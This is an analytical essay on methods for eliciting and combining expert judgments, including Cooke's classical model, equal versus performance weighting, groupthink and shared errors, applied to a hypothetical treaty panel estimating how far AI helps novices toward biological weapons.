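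An expert could avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. The analyst assumes that the expert's probability is spread evenly within each bin, and calculates:

Information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

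Here r₁ to r₄ are the four bins' shares of the whole interval. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the interval scores zero, and halving the width of a 90% range adds roughly 0.6. The expert's information score is the average of these scores over all the calibration questions. Because the interval depends on everyone's answers, scores from different panels are not comparable.

### From scores to weights

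The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores, gives zero weight to anyone whose accuracy score is below a cut-off, and scales the remaining products so that they add up to 100%. With a cut-off of 0.05, A's product is 0.83 out of a total of 1.05, so A gets 79% of the weight and C gets 21%.

The product of the accuracy and information scores mostly reflects accuracy, because accuracy scores vary far more. Expert B's information score is twice expert A's, but A's accuracy score is about 460 times B's. Even without a cut-off, B would get only 0.3% of the weight.

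Analysts often choose the cut-off by trying each possible value, scoring the resulting pool on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keeping the value that gives the pool the highest product. With these three experts, they would compare A alone, A with C, and all three. This optimisation can leave very few people with any influence. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists the scores from 33 studies. In 14 of them, the optimised pool has exactly the same scores as the best single expert, which suggests that one person received all the weight.

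These are global weights, which are the same for every target question. Analysts can also calculate item weights, which use an expert's informativeness on each question instead of their average across questions. Experts then have less influence on questions where they give wide ranges.

### Pooling the answers

Now suppose A, B and C answer the repeat-trial question. The table shows their quantiles, as percentages of the AI group, and three ways of combining them.

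| | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Expert B | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Expert C | 1 | 10 | 60 |
| Equal-weight pool | 2.3 | 21 | 53 |
| Performance-weighted pool | 2.5 | 12 | 49 |
| Plain average of the quantiles | 8.3 | 15.7 | 40 |

Both pools use linear pooling. For any possible result, the analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' probabilities that the true figure is lower. For example, A sees a 73% chance that the true figure is below 21.3%, B a 17% chance and C a 60% chance. The plain average of these is 50%, so 21.3% is the median of the equal-weight pool.

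The equal-weight pool gives a 55% chance that more than a fifth of the novices succeed, while the performance-weighted pool gives 32%. The difference comes mainly from B, who puts 90% of the probability on a success rate between 20% and 30%. With equal weights, B's overconfidence raises the median well above what the other two experts expect.

Using item weights would only reduce A's weight from 79% to 76%. On this question, A's information score is 0.69 and C's is 0.33, assuming the possible answers range from 0% to about 66%.

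### Why averaging quantiles misleads

Averaging the experts' quantiles hides their disagreement, as the IDEA example showed. Cooke and colleagues give an extreme case in which one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and the other's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the answer. It is also no wider than either expert's own range, even though those ranges don't overlap.

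The width of an averaged range is always the average of the experts' widths, however far apart the ranges are. In the repeat-trial example, the three widths are 26, 10 and 59 points, so the averaged range is about 32 points wide, while the equal-weight pool's range is about 51 points wide.

Past studies confirm that averaging quantiles produces overconfidence. The averaged quantiles had an accuracy score below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, and below 0.001 in nine. The equal-weight pool fell below 0.05 in only one study.

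Logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the experts' probability densities instead of adding them, has a similar weakness. Williams and colleagues point out in their comparison of pooling methods for a clinical trial that a value one expert considers impossible becomes impossible for the whole group. If two experts' distributions don't overlap, there is no pooled distribution.

Pooling experts' distributions also gives more accurate best guesses than averaging their medians. Across 570 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the experts' medians was typically 1.46 times as far from the truth as the median of the equal-weight pool, and 1.65 times as far as the median of a performance-weighted pool. They describe these as error reductions of 46% and 65%, but the ratios correspond to reductions of about 32% and 39%.

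Most of this improvement therefore comes from asking for full distributions and pooling them properly, which requires no calibration questions. The additional gain from performance weighting may also be overstated, because the comparison appears to use the same questions that determined the weights.

### Performance weighting on unseen questions

The fairest test would score both pools against the answers to the target questions, but analysts seldom learn those answers. Cooke and colleagues therefore used cross-validation. They calculated the weights from about 80% of a study's calibration questions, tested both pools on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. A study with ten calibration questions has 45 such splits, each using eight questions to set the weights and two to test the pools.

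They applied this test to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weighting had the higher average product of accuracy and information in 42 of them. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur less than one time in five million. The geometric mean of the ratio between the two methods' products was 1.63 in favour of performance weighting.

This advantage came entirely from narrower distributions. Accuracy scores averaged 0.43 with performance weighting and 0.54 with equal weighting. A perfectly accurate forecaster would average about 0.5, so neither figure is worrying. But two test questions are barely enough to distinguish an accurate pool from an overconfident one, and narrower distributions directly raise the product. The ratio of 1.63 is good evidence that performance weighting makes answers more informative with little loss of accuracy, but it does not mean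 that the answers are 63% closer to the truth.

The benefit also varies greatly between panels. Among the 33 studies in Colson and Cooke's earlier analysis, which are part of the 49, the ratio ranged from 0.44 to about 7.5. In the worst case, the San Diego study, performance weighting had looked clearly better when the analysts scored it on the same questions used to set the weights, so a panel that relies only on that comparison can be badly misled.

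Performance weighting works best when a panel includes at least one excellent judge. In the 49 studies, the typical ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was lower. Language models show a similar pattern. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) weighted models with a different score, and this helped more when the models varied in quality than when all of them were strong.

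### Are the differences between experts real?

Differences in scores might reflect tiredness, distraction or luck with the questions instead of skill. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel. An invented expert might receive one member's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on. They made 1,000 shuffled panels for each study and compared them with the real panel.

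If the differences were only noise, the real panel's average accuracy score should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Some people seem to be consistently better than others at judging their own uncertainty, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that noise could explain the results in about a fifth of the studies.

This finding doesn't also refute the view that equal weighting is at least as good as performance weighting, although they argue that it does. Experts can differ in skill even when ten questions are too few to measure the differences well, and weights based on poor measurements can do worse than equal weights. The shuffling test also doesn't test whether skill on the calibration questions carries over to the target questions.

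Hanea and colleagues write that researchers still disagree about the merits of performance weighting. Cooke is also an author of both large cross-validation studies, but he and his colleagues have published the data, so critics can check the results. Several critics have tested the method themselves.

### Clemen's two questions

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the scoring encourages experts to report their honest beliefs about each question and whether the method performs well on questions that were not used to set the weights.

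The concern about honesty is justified, at least in principle. In the example above, C had no misses and scored 0.55. C could have raised that score to 0.83 by deliberately giving an absurdly high range on one question and an absurdly low one on another. Making those two ranges very narrow would also have improved C's information score.

Cooke replies that the scoring rewards honesty over a long series of questions, and that scoring each question separately has worse consequences. For example, an expert might give a 50% chance of heads for each of 100 coin tosses. If each toss is scored separately, the total is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, so one cannot tell from the total that the coin was biased.

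Cooke's other example is less convincing. Two forecasters predict rain on 1,000 days, each using the same ten probabilities from 5% to 95% equally often. When the first says 35%, it rains 35% of the time, and the other probabilities are just as reliable. With the second, it always rains when the forecast is 55% or higher and never when it is 45% or lower. A common question-by-question score ranks the second forecaster higher, whom Cooke considers massively inaccurate. But anyone planning around the weather would also prefer the second forecaster, whose forecasts perfectly separate rainy days from dry ones.

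Still, a treaty panel has only about 15 calibration questions, which is too few to rely on long-run results. A facilitator who asks experts to explain their ranges would probably notice an absurd one, which is a good reason to run the test in live interviews.

Clemen examined performance on new questions by removing one calibration question at a time, recalculating the weights, and testing the pool on the removed question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about one time in five.

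Colson and Cooke object that this test is biased against performance weighting, because removing a question tends to increase the weight of whoever answered it badly. Suppose one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and half of the tosses land heads. The two experts deserve equal weight, and their pool correctly gives heads a 50% chance. If the analyst removes one toss that landed tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The new pool gives tails, the result it is tested on, only a 32% chance.

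The bias is real, and testing on larger groups of questions reduces it. But even according to the reply, a single question can have a large effect on the weights. In one nuclear safety study that Cooke presents, an expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100% depending on which of the 23 questions the analyst removed.

### Rewarding closeness to the truth

The accuracy score does not measure how far the true answer falls from the expert's median. An expert whose 95th percentile is 30% gets the same score whether the true answer is 31% or 90%. In 2011, Flandoli, Giorgi and colleagues proposed a rival model that gives higher scores to experts whose central values are closer to the truth. They compared it with the classical model, equal weighting and individual experts on data from five elicitations.

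Colson and Cooke report that the classical model generally had better statistical accuracy than equal weighting or the rival model in those tests, although the comparison relied on new code whose results don't match the standard software's. They also object to measuring closeness to the true values because calibration questions use different units, and an error in bacteria counts can't naturally be added to an error in micrograms per litre.

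That objection is weaker for a panel on AI and biology, since most of its calibration questions would have percentages as answers. Even so, an error of two percentage points matters more when the true answer is 3% than when it is 50%. The better reason to keep the classical score is that governments need to know how uncertain the experts are, and rewarding good central estimates does not encourage honest ranges. A panel could also report how far each pool's estimates typically fall from the true answers, as a further check.

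### When a few questions decide the weights

The elicitation by Williams and colleagues shows that a low weight can depend on a few calibration questions. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten calibration questions, six about percentages and four about numbers of patients per 100,000 people. One specialist received zero weight, but would have received the highest weight of the three, 45%, without the four questions about patients per 100,000. That specialist may have had more trouble with the unfamiliar scale than with the disease.

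Weights can be just as unstable with a larger panel. Cooke and colleagues describe a 2018 study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. They recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%.

Defenders of the model have a partial answer. Cooke (2008) wrote that analysts routinely remove each question and each expert in turn and recalculate the pooled answer. If it hardly changes, changes in the weights don't matter much. But if it changes a lot, the check reveals the problem without fixing it. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their cross-validation supports the method in general and not any particular set of weights, whereas governments would be looking at one particular set.

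### Questions that surprise everyone together

The accuracy score assumes that the calibration questions are independent, but questions about the same trial or AI model are not. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, October 2026) showed how much this can distort the scores. If the next AI model is far better than anyone expected, the score may count that one surprise as several mistakes, even for an expert who judged the uncertainty well.

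Calleo simulated experts whose probabilities were right. If the score worked properly, about 5% of them would score below 0.05. With strongly dependent questions, the share was 14% for ten questions, 25% for twenty and 68% for a hundred. Adding questions made the problem worse because each one repeated much of the same evidence. The effect was larger for generalists than for well-informed specialists, whose knowledge reduced the surprises that affected many answers at once. Superforecasters on a treaty panel could therefore receive less weight for a reason unrelated to how well they judge their own uncertainty.

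The simplest correction is to replace N in the accuracy formula with an effective number of questions. If ten questions carry only as much information as five independent ones, the value of 2N × I halves. In the invented example, this raises B's accuracy score from 0.0018 to 0.057, just above the cut-off, even though the ranges and true answers are unchanged. The weights become 68% for A, 8% for B and 23% for C, and the pooled median rises from about 12% to about 14%.

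Calleo also reanalysed 45 published studies. In 29% of them, more than 5% of the total weight would have moved to different experts if every ten questions had carried only as much information as eight independent ones. In three studies where Calleo could estimate the dependence, 18 to 21 questions carried only about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

Two of those three panels judged political violence and terrorism, subjects close to the question of who might attempt a biological attack. In the political violence study, all 15 experts who answered every question had accuracy scores below 0.001, yet the standard method gave one of them 98% of the weight. The correction reduced this to 85%, but the panel as a whole still looked poorly calibrated. In the terrorism study, the correction raised one expert's accuracy score from 0.015 to 0.079, but the score stayed below 0.05 under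 other reasonable assumptions about the dependence.

In Calleo's simulations, pools weighted by the corrected scores did about as well on new questions as the ordinary performance-weighted pools, or slightly worse. The harsh classical score mostly penalised experts who were in fact miscalibrated. The correction does make an individual's score fairer, which would matter a great deal to a government whose expert had failed.

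Optimising the cut-off made more difference. Without a cut-off, performance-weighted pools had errors 13% to 19% smaller than those of equal-weight pools. With an optimised cut-off, their errors ranged from about 6% smaller to 1% larger. The experts were invented, and many were miscalibrated by design, but the result suggests that a panel using performance weights should skip the optimisation and give every expert the weight their scores produce.

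### When a state's expert gets no weight

Suppose a government nominated B and then learns that B spent weeks on the elicitation, but that the main result gives B's estimate no weight. The government might say that the questions favoured people who know American laboratories, or that the panel had found a mathematical way to silence a dissenter. It could then use the consensus rule to block the report.

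Such a government could reasonably argue that four questions reversed an expert's standing in the clinical trial study, and that Calleo's correction would give B some weight. It could also ask for the results with each question removed in turn. If B's weight depended on one or two questions, the panel would find it hard to defend giving B zero weight.

Zero weights would also be common. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 studies had accuracy scores below 0.05. At that rate, a fixed cut-off of 0.05 would leave only two or three members of a ten-person panel with any influence, and about one panel in 18 would have no members with any. Without the cut-off, no expert would be formally excluded, but a weight of 0.3% would do little to satisfy B's government.

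The panel could reduce the offence by explaining what the score measures. A low score usually means that an expert's ranges were too narrow, which is common even among people who know their subject well. A zero weight also does not rule out the expert's answer. In the repeat-trial example, B's 90% range was 20% to 30%, and the performance-weighted pool still gives a 22% chance that the result lies in that range, because A and C consider such results possible.

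Diplomats would have to understand the method well enough to defend it to their own governments. Cooke and colleagues observe that officials who cannot explain it to their superiors are unlikely to adopt it. Averaging the ten distributions is much easier to explain than weighting them by a p-value multiplied by relative information.

If a treaty panel combines its experts' estimates into one distribution, equal weighting should provide the main result. Equal-weight pools have a good record of statistical accuracy, and performance weighting mainly makes the answer narrower. For a possible epidemic, a range that is somewhat too wide is usually a less serious mistake than one that is too narrow. The drawback of equal weighting is that an overconfident expert such as B can move the median a long way.

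The panel should therefore publish a performance-weighted result next to the main one for questions similar to the test questions, such as the repeat-trial question. If the two medians were 21% and 12%, as in the example, governments would learn that the answer depends heavily on which experts they trust. The analyst should give each expert their score in private and publish the weights under code letters. The report should include every expert's reasons, whatever their weight.

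## Group pressure, shared errors and lasting disagreement

Weights determine how much each expert's answer counts, but they cannot undo what happened before the experts answered. The experts may have followed one another, kept useful knowledge to themselves, or relied on the same flawed study. These are separate problems, although people often call any bad group judgment "groupthink". A safeguard against one can make another worse. For example, keeping experts apart prevents them from pressuring one another but also from sharing what they know.

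### Conformity

The psychologist Irving Janis made the word "groupthink" famous in 1972. He compared American policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion with successes such as the Marshall Plan. He argued that close-knit, isolated groups with a forceful leader value agreement so highly that they stop examining alternatives.

The theory has held up only in part. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, found that hundreds of publications cited it but only tens had tested it, and Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) called the evidence "at best, mixed". In the most ambitious reanalysis that Esser reviewed, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared ten historical decisions. They confirmed that faulty structure and procedures contribute to groupthink, but found no support for Janis's central claim that a group's closeness does too. If they are right, a treaty panel should worry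 more about its procedures than about how close its members are.

Another reanalysis in Esser's review, by Clark McCauley, found that members agreed in public without being convinced in two of six groupthink decisions. In the other four, they came to believe the group's view. Private estimates let a silent doubter answer honestly, but they do not correct the view of someone who has already adopted the group's mistake.

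People move towards one another's estimates even without pressure. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in separate cubicles, in groups of 12. They paid the students for accurate answers to questions such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times, and between answers they saw the group's average, all 12 estimates, or nothing.

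When students saw others' estimates, their own estimates converged, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident. A government that took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

However, the individual students did get closer to the truth. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the truth is 13 and three people answer 4, 10 and 16. Their average is 10, so its squared error is 9, which is the average individual squared error of 33 minus a variance of 24. If they move to 8, 10 and 12, the squared error of their average is still 9 and the average individual squared error falls to about 12, but the truth now lies outside the range of their answers.

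*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a larger experiment that Becker and his colleagues published in 2017 as a reply. They recruited 1,360 people online and put most of them in networks of 40. In some networks everyone had the same number of contacts, and in others one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. Participants gave an estimate, saw the average of their contacts' estimates, and revised their own twice.

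In the equal networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43% and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. The group's average did not improve when people revised without seeing anyone else's answers. The equal networks did better because people with accurate first answers tended to change them less, which gave those answers more influence. Becker calculates that the earlier experiment was too small to detect a gain of this size.

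The networks with one dominant member did not reliably become more accurate. The error of the group's average fell by 43% when that person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. On a treaty panel, a famous virologist could sway an open discussion in the same way.

Equal influence isn't always best, though. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including both of these. Equal influence worked better when first estimates were spread fairly evenly around the middle. When a few were enormous, groups did better if some members had more influence, because extreme answers pull a plain average towards them. In the Swiss murder question, the true figure was 198 and the median first estimate was 170, but the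 average was 838.

This matters for estimates of the chance of an attack, which often range over several orders of magnitude. Reporting the median alongside the average is a safer way to limit the effect of extreme answers than letting the panel's chair dominate, because the influential person in the analysis is a random member and could easily be wrong.

### Knowledge that only one member has

Groups also fail when a member knows something important and nobody else hears it. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. More than four-fifths of the groups chose the best candidate when every student had all the information, but fewer than a quarter did when the researchers divided that candidate's strengths among the members so that nobody saw them all.

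The students could have pooled all their information by talking, but facts that everyone already knows are more likely to come up in discussion. Suppose each of ten experts has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all ten know has a 97% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7¹⁰), while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance.

On a treaty panel, the laboratory manager might be the only member who knows how often beginners ruin their first cell cultures. Before any discussion, the facilitator could ask each expert to write down one relevant fact that colleagues may not know, and then make sure that the group considers every fact. A security reviewer would have to read the facts before the group sees them.

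### Errors that everyone shares

Experts can answer privately, share everything they know and still all be wrong in the same way. This is a serious danger when they assess AI and biological weapons risk, because they will all have read the same few studies. If the Active Site trial's participants were unusually clumsy, every expert who relied on the trial will be misled in the same direction.

Asking many people to forecast the results of that trial did not remove a shared error. Most of the 77 forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed, as Active Site had when planning the trial.

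A short calculation shows how much independent information a panel loses. If *n* experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent experts:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent experts (10 ÷ 5.5). Averaging their estimates reduces the typical error to 74% of a single expert's, compared with 32% if the errors were independent. A hundred such experts would be worth 1.98 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above two. If the organisers could reduce the correlation to 0.2 by choosing people with different training, ten experts would be worth about 3.6 independent ones.

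The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and nobody knows the figure for a panel on AI and biology. Nobody can infer it from the experts' agreement, because ten experts can agree just as closely when they share a mistake as when they are right.

| Problem | Delphi | IDEA | Classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Anonymity removes rank and personality, but experts still see the group's median | Private estimates protect silent doubters, but a persuasive speaker can sway the group | Strong protection if experts answer separately |
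| Unshared knowledge | Written reasons spread it if experts write it down and the summary includes it | Best chance, because experts can question one another | Little help, though someone with special knowledge may earn more weight |
| Shared error | No cure, and feedback may strengthen it | Discussion may expose a misread study, but not a flaw that everyone has missed | Calibration questions may reveal it if they involve the same mistake, but cannot correct it |

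No protocol can correct an error that every expert shares, because it can only work with what the experts already believe. Performance weighting helps if one expert avoids the error and the calibration questions happen to test for it. Simulated experts are unlikely to help, since Jackson and colleagues warn that a language model's estimates reflect its training data, which presumably includes many of the same papers the experts have read.

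The remedy for shared errors is new evidence from a different source, such as a laboratory trial by another team with different participants. Until then, a panel can ask each expert how their estimate would change if the most influential study were wrong. If every estimate would change a lot, the pooled range is probably too narrow.

### Did the forecasters learn or follow?

After the Active Site trial ended, Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the results, showed them one another's forecasts, and surveyed them again. The range covering the middle half of the estimates of outbreak risk narrowed substantially. Parry and colleagues suggest that seeing the results and the other forecasts increased consensus.

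That may be right, but the survey cannot show whether the range narrowed because people learned from the trial, moved towards the group or simply thought again. Twelve of the original 77 did not return, and their absence would also have narrowed the range if they held unusually high or low views.

Learning from the trial may not fully explain why forecasters lowered their estimates. The most accurate forecasters were the least surprised by the results, so they should have had the least reason to lower theirs. Yet six of the 15 most accurate forecasters did so, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40% of each group. This is only weak evidence, because the groups were small and even the most accurate forecasters had mostly expected AI to help more than it did.

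An experiment could separate the explanations by randomly dividing forecasters into four groups:

| | Others' forecasts hidden | Others' forecasts shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Trial result hidden** | Measures second thoughts | Adds the effect of other people |
| **Trial result shown** | Adds the effect of the evidence | Shows both effects together |

Organisers would compare how far each group's estimates narrowed, counting only people who answered both times. With 65 people, each group would have about 16, and one group's spread would have to be roughly 1.7 times another's for the difference to be statistically significant. The experiment would therefore need several hundred people.

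It would also need questions whose answers the organisers could later check. Moving towards other people's estimates is sensible if they know more, so convergence alone doesn't prove that anyone gave in to pressure. People have learned something if their ranges narrow and still contain the truth as often as they should, but if the narrower ranges miss it more often, the agreement has made the group overconfident.

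A panel of ten is too small for this experiment, but it can keep the two influences separate. If the results of an important trial come out between the two rounds, the facilitator should collect an extra set of private estimates before showing panelists each other's answers.

### When discussion leaves people apart

Superforecasters and experts still disagreed after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they exchanged forecasts, argued in teams and tried to persuade one another from June to October 2022. Williams reports their final forecasts in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The median biorisk expert gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity over a five-year period, while the median superforecaster gave 4%. For natural pathogens, the figures were 8.14% and 3.63%.

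The same results show a wider gap on human extinction from an engineered pathogen. The experts put the chance at 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01%. Participants never debated this question, so the gap shows that the groups disagreed, but not that discussion failed to bring them together. The organisers feared that written arguments about it could reveal dangerous ideas, so they asked about it only in private surveys before and after the tournament. Only seven of the 14 biorisk experts completed the second survey.

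On the questions they did debate, participants often disagreed about which past events to count. Some counted only confirmed biological attacks, while others included attempts and suspected cases. They also disagreed about how hard it would be to make a sufficiently deadly pathogen, and whether anyone would want such an indiscriminate weapon. They argued for months but couldn't settle these points because there was little new evidence.

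The experts' answers were also hard to reconcile with each other. They expected 3.4 biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, while the superforecasters expected 2. But the experts' median forecast for attacks with at least 100,000 deaths was zero, lower than the superforecasters'. It is hard to see why they then gave the higher estimate for a far larger disaster. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates to the individual routes, or may have had other routes in mind. Different people may also have answered each question, since most of the biological questions were optional. A facilitator who noticed such a mismatch could ask the experts to explain it before they gave their second estimates.

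The tournament shows that a panel should not count on longer discussion to produce agreement, though it doesn't show which group was right. Cooke (2007) describes the process by which experts come to agree as "the scientific method itself".

### Should the panel combine the answers at all?

If experts remain divided, a single combined number may hide what governments most need to know, as David Keith argued in a 1996 article, *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?*. Experts often disagree because they have different theories of how the world works, and the share of experts who hold a theory is not the probability that it is true. Keith preferred to test whether the decision depends on which expert is right.

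Suppose six experts think that the main barrier for novices is practical skill, and four think that it was wrong advice from the older models. The first group sees a 5% chance that more than a fifth of the AI group will succeed in a repeat of the Active Site trial, and the second sees a 61% chance. Weighting all ten experts equally gives 27%. If the organisers had recruited four people from the first group and six from the second, the result would have been nearly 40%, without any new evidence about novices or AI.

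The engineer and policy scholar Granger Morgan takes a similar position in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). He argues that combining experts' judgments can make sense when the experts broadly agree about the science. When they rely on very different models of how things work, analysts should analyze the decision separately under each view and see how much the difference matters. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, likewise suggests that differing judgments may reveal schools of thought and may be better kept separate.

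There are good reasons to combine the experts' estimates even when they still disagree. A government deciding how much to spend on safeguards has to give some weight to each view, even if only implicitly. If the panel offers ten separate answers, officials can choose the expert they like best or average the numbers in their heads. A published rule for combining the answers is easier to criticise than these private choices. An equal-weight pool also keeps the high and low estimates in view.

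Keith's objection applies most strongly to a pooled number published alone, so the panel should publish the individual answers beside it. The panel should also choose in advance a result that would matter to governments, such as more than a fifth of the novices succeeding. Someone who has not seen the estimates could then sort the experts into groups by their written reasons. If the groups' estimates of the probability of that result differ by more than, say, 30 percentage points, the report should open with the separate views. That cut-off is arbitrary, but choosing it beforehand prevents anyone from adjusting it to suit the answer.

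Experts who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree about what to do. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can give very different estimates of damage but rank safeguards in the same order. A panel should therefore also ask which safeguards would reduce the risk most, since agreement on that may be more useful to governments than a compromise on the probability.

### A sample report

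Elicitation reports often omit information that readers need to judge them. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, a review of health studies, found the reporting poor. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends exploring how sensitive the results are to the choice of method. The invented report below does this for the repeat-trial question. It starts with each expert's estimate of the percentage of the AI group who complete all three core tasks.

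| Expert | 5% | 50% | 95% | Main barrier in 2025 | Performance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | Practical skill | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 12 | Practical skill | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 14 | Practical skill | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 15 | Practical skill | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 18 | Practical skill | 20% |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 20 | Practical skill | 0% |
| 7 | 8 | 18 | 35 | Wrong advice | 40% |
| 8 | 10 | 22 | 40 | Wrong advice | 0% |
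| 9 | 12 | 25 | 45 | Wrong advice | 15% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 60 | Wrong advice | 0% |

The next table pools the full distributions in several ways.

| Pool | 5% | 50% | 95% | Chance that more than a fifth succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical-skill group, equal weights | 2 | 6 | 19 | 5% |
| Wrong-advice group, equal weights | 9 | 24 | 55 | 61% |
| All ten, equal weights | 2 | 11 | 46 | 27% |
| All ten, performance weights | 3 | 13 | 41 | 30% |

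A Delphi summary would give a median of 8% for the ten best estimates, with the middle half between 6% and 22%. Here the choice of weights moves the pooled median by only two percentage points, while the two groups' medians are 18 points apart, so the report should spend more space on the reasons for the split than on the weighting rule.

The first group might expect most novices to keep failing at laboratory work, because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt to produce a virus, and one failure could block every later step. The second group might believe that better advice would have prevented many of the failures, citing the reanalysis of the novices' notebooks and a remark by Hong and colleagues that specialised biology models released since the trial make significantly fewer errors. It might also give more weight to the computer-based study, in which Zhang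 and colleagues concluded that AI can let people with limited training match or exceed experts.

The last part of the report states what evidence would change each group's mind, and by how much. One useful study would use the same harmless tasks as the original trial, but have a person give novices correct advice on every choice they can make before starting the practical work.

| Result of the study | Group that would revise most | Median estimate now | Median estimate afterwards |
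|---|---|---|---|
| Most novices still fail | Wrong advice | 24% | 10% |
| Most novices succeed | Practical skill | 6% | 20% |

The experts should record these figures before the study begins. If they later refuse to revise their estimates, they will have to explain what they think was wrong with the study.
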